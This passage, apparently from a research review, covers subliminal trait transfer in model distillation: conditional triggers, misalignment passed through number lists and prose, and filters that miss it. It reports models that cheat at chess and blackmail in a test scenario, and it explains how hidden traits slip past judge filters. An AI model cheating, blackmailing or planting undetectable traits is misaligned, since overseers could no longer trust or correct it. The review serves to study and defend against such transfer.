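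The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, after the same filter. It then explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This was the strongest of three runs with different random networks. In the other two, the student explained 21% and 25%, slightly less than a linear formula did. The evidence that students learn the nonlinear part of such a function is therefore thin.

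A student trained on sampled tokens explained none of the variance, but it always answered in the correct format, four whole numbers. The untrained model used that format in 0.1% of cases. Learning the format takes a single change that helps with every input, while learning the function takes many small, precise changes that sampling noise can hide.

Letter counting transferred through sampled tokens alone. Students trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions correctly counted a letter's occurrences in a string of words 44.1% of the time, versus 26.6% for control students. When the experimenters restricted both the teacher's and the student's LoRA updates to the attention layers, accuracy rose to 59.8%. The restriction may have helped because, like a low rank, it leaves the student fewer ways to fit the answers.

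A steering vector trained directly on the counting task reached 48.8%. On strings with 11 to 15 occurrences, more than the teacher's training included, the vector scored 0% and the attention-only student scored 11.1%. The student had therefore learned something that the best single-layer vector did not capture. No system prompt raised the untrained model above 29.8%.

### A conditional behaviour

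The experimenters also trained teachers to answer in French if a question contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers then wrote lists of numbers, and students were trained to match the teachers' token probabilities on about 90,000 of these lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of questions with female names (15.0% to 38.8% for individual students) and never on questions with male names or no names. They also did so for female names that were not in the teachers' training data. The lists were a favourable sample because the experimenters had kept only the half most characteristic of the teacher.

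A student trained on sampled tokens also acquired the behaviour, but it needed 4.5 million lists and peaked at only 17.0%. Its teacher differed from the original model by a single steering vector. Adding the same vector to every question can still produce a conditional behaviour, because later layers combine the vector with their representation of the name. A simple change to the network may therefore be enough to produce a trait that looks complicated.

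Feng and colleagues repeated both experiments at different LoRA ranks. Their counting teacher, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 93% of questions correctly, compared with 10% for the untrained model. Its students trained on ordinary instructions, while students of the French-switching teacher trained on number lists. To estimate how many directions each trait needed, Feng and colleagues kept only the largest singular components of the teacher's update in each module.

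| | Letter counting | French after female names |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer by LoRA rank | About equal from 1 to 128 | Strongest at 3 to 8, weaker at 1 and 2 and from 32 up |
| Full fine-tuning | About half the gain of LoRA students | None at any learning rate |
| Directions in the teacher's update | Two keep most of the skill | One keeps nearly all French answers; the full gap in log-probability needs about three |

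They suggest that lowering the rank strengthens transfer until the rank is too low for the trait. The French results fit this, but the counting results show no such optimum. Each trait had only one teacher, so the best student rank might instead depend on the rank of the teacher's adapter. Transfer of the French behaviour was also still rising when training stopped. The fully fine-tuned students did not acquire this behaviour, but they matched the teacher's probabilities as well as the LoRA students did, so poor imitation does not explain the failure.

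### From number lists to images

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* tested whether a preference learned from numbers also affects pictures. The image generator Qwen-Image 2.1 uses the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to encode its text prompts. The experimenters trained students of this model on 100,000 number lists from prompted teachers, then replaced the original encoder with each student and left the rest of the generator unchanged. The table shows the change in the share of images showing the student's trait.

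| Student's trait | Prompt | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 (3.7 to 14.6) |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 (2.1 to 15.2) |
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 (2.6 to 16.7) |
| Lion | "My favorite animal." | +4.7 (1.0 to 9.4) |
| Tiger | "A predator." | +4.2 (0.5 to 8.3) |
| Colours | Nine prompts | +0.6 (0.1 to 1.6) |
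| Art styles | 16 scenes | +0.8 (0.0 to 2.0) |
| Patterns | 16 scenes | −1.6 (−3.1 to −0.4) |

These figures show that a leopard preference can transfer in a different model and with more data than in the experiments where it did not. Because the animal prompts gave the model an opportunity to express the preference, the figures do not indicate how often it would appear in ordinary use.

The students acquired the colour traits, but the colours hardly appeared in the images. When the students processed unrelated pictures, their internal representations shifted toward the trait about as much for colours as for animals. The images showed a difference because of how the generator uses the encoded prompt. Much of the student's change is a constant vector added to every token, which can change which animal appears. The colour of a dress depends mainly on the token "dress", and the vector moves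 that token too little to change the colour. A test of one behaviour can therefore miss a trait that has already changed the student's weights.

### Misaligned behaviour

Harmful behaviour follows the same pattern. In another experiment from *Beyond Owls*, a steering vector made Qwen3.6-27B cheat at a chess game that it could not win fairly. Students trained to match the steered teacher's probabilities on 100,000 number lists attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. Each student played only 64 games, but all three of the steered teacher's students attempted to cheat in at least half of theirs.

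Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied teachers that had learned to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Students started from the original aligned model and trained on general questions in one of three ways. Some fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, some matched its full token probabilities on those answers, and some used on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token. A judge model had removed harmful or incoherent answers from the teacher's text. The table gives the share of responses that were misaligned but coherent.

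| | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.8% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Student, teacher's answers | 27.1% | 29.8% | 26.3% |
| Student, full probabilities | 39.7% | 39.9% | 36.0% |
| Student, on-policy | 38.9% | 41.2% | 36.5% |

On-policy students acquired more misalignment than students trained on the teacher's answers, even though they trained on none of the teacher's text. First-order theory predicts this ordering. For small D, the KL divergence has the same form in both directions, so on-policy distillation has the same average first step, η J^T F J D, as matching full probabilities. It is also less noisy than training on sampled answers because it multiplies each token's gradient by the difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities. Its noise therefore shrinks with D, while ordinary fine-tuning on sampled tokens stays noisy however close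 the two models are. These teachers had changed a great deal, so the theory explains the ordering of the methods better than the amounts of misalignment.

The general questions were not strictly unrelated to the trait, and mildly bad advice could have passed the filter. Mathematics problems are a cleaner test. Llama students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on correct reference solutions, which the teacher had not written, gave misaligned responses 21.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The original model is a fair control because a student trained to match its own starting probabilities has zero gradient and does not change. Training on the general questions with the same method produced a much higher rate, 71.5%.

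Askin and colleagues also combined one teacher's probabilities with answers written by a model that was misaligned in another area. The student's pattern of misalignment followed the teacher that supplied the probabilities. In the theory, this teacher determines D, while the text determines the Jacobian and therefore how much of D is visible.

Traits can also pass through scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports transfer from a judge model that only graded the student's samples. Transfer disappeared when the experimenters removed the difference in rewards between judges. Only some pairs of traits transferred, and which ones did varied between students.

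### Phantom transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, trained students on prose answers instead of number lists. They prompted teachers to favour a person, country or religion, then used word filters and a judge model to remove explicit references to it from the answers. Students from a different model family from the teacher still acquired the preference. After training on a Gemma teacher's answers, a Llama student showed a preference for Ronald Reagan in 74% of its test answers and a Qwen student in 96%. The rate was 0% for students trained on answers from an unprompted teacher.

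The text contains hints of the trait. In the data from a teacher that favoured the United Kingdom, one answer listed "bin liners" among forgotten party supplies, and another began a message of sympathy with "Oh, love". A stricter judge later removed both. If the text had no such hints, the trait's transfer to an unrelated model would be a serious problem for the first-order account, which gives that model no reason to move in the teacher's direction.

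Feng and colleagues searched the data from a teacher that favoured Catholicism for words such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about one answer in 200. A newer judge model rejected about half of a sample of these answers, but only 2% of the others. When students were trained on a fresh dataset filtered by the newer judge, they named Catholicism about half as often at rank 1, though this comparison used one seed. The remaining effect could come from hints that the judge missed.

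Two other results suggest that the meaning of the answers carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues found that open-ended instructions transferred the preference much more strongly than narrower ones, and open-ended answers leave more room for a teacher's sentiment. The preference also often survived paraphrasing by another model, which keeps an answer's meaning but changes the exact words, where a model-specific signal would be. A comment on *Subliminal learning across models*, an earlier report of the effect, gives the association between gold and Catholicism as an example of a hint carried by meaning. Phantom transfer is therefore weak evidence about unrelated data, but good evidence that students can learn from associations too faint for current filters to catch.

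### Filtering, base models and testing

Filters remove individual examples, so they can miss a trait that is spread weakly across all of them. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five datasets an answer came from, and it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A signal this weak is little use for rejecting single answers, but a student trained on thousands of them can accumulate it. Filtering also failed in on-policy distillation, where students became just as misaligned when Askin and colleagues removed misaligned samples during training.

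Replacing some of the teacher's answers can reduce a leaked trait more than deleting them. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) trained a Nemotron model on answers from a Gemma model that blackmailed in nearly every run of a test scenario. The student's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%, but having a third model answer those prompts lowered it to 8.7%. The new answers trained the student toward different behavior on the prompts that mattered, while after deletion the remaining data still trained it toward the teacher's behavior. A developer can use this method only after identifying which prompts matter.

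Choosing a student from a different model family does much less to stop traits from transferring through prose than through number lists. In addition to the blackmail result, Conmy found that Gemma's tendency to express distress passed to a Qwen base model even after a judge had removed every answer with visible negative emotion. A developer who wants to train a student on a teacher's prose without passing on the teacher's faults should therefore choose a teacher that lacks them.

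Testing after training should cover the teacher's known faults, including in areas far from the training data. It should use both the system prompt from training and others, and both open-ended tasks and direct questions. Such tests can still miss conditional behaviour. The students that switched to French did so only when a question contained a female name, so a test without such names would have missed the switch.

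Inspecting a student's weights can reveal a trait without the need to guess which question would elicit it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* introduces a "weight lens", which measures how strongly the student's LoRA update writes along the direction that represents a word in the original model. Among 12,688 English words, the trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. It ranked first for 14 of the 15 colour students, whose colours had barely appeared in images. The method requires access to the weights and a trait that a word or short phrase can name. Animals and colours are easy to name this way, but a skill or a rule about when to misbehave may not be.
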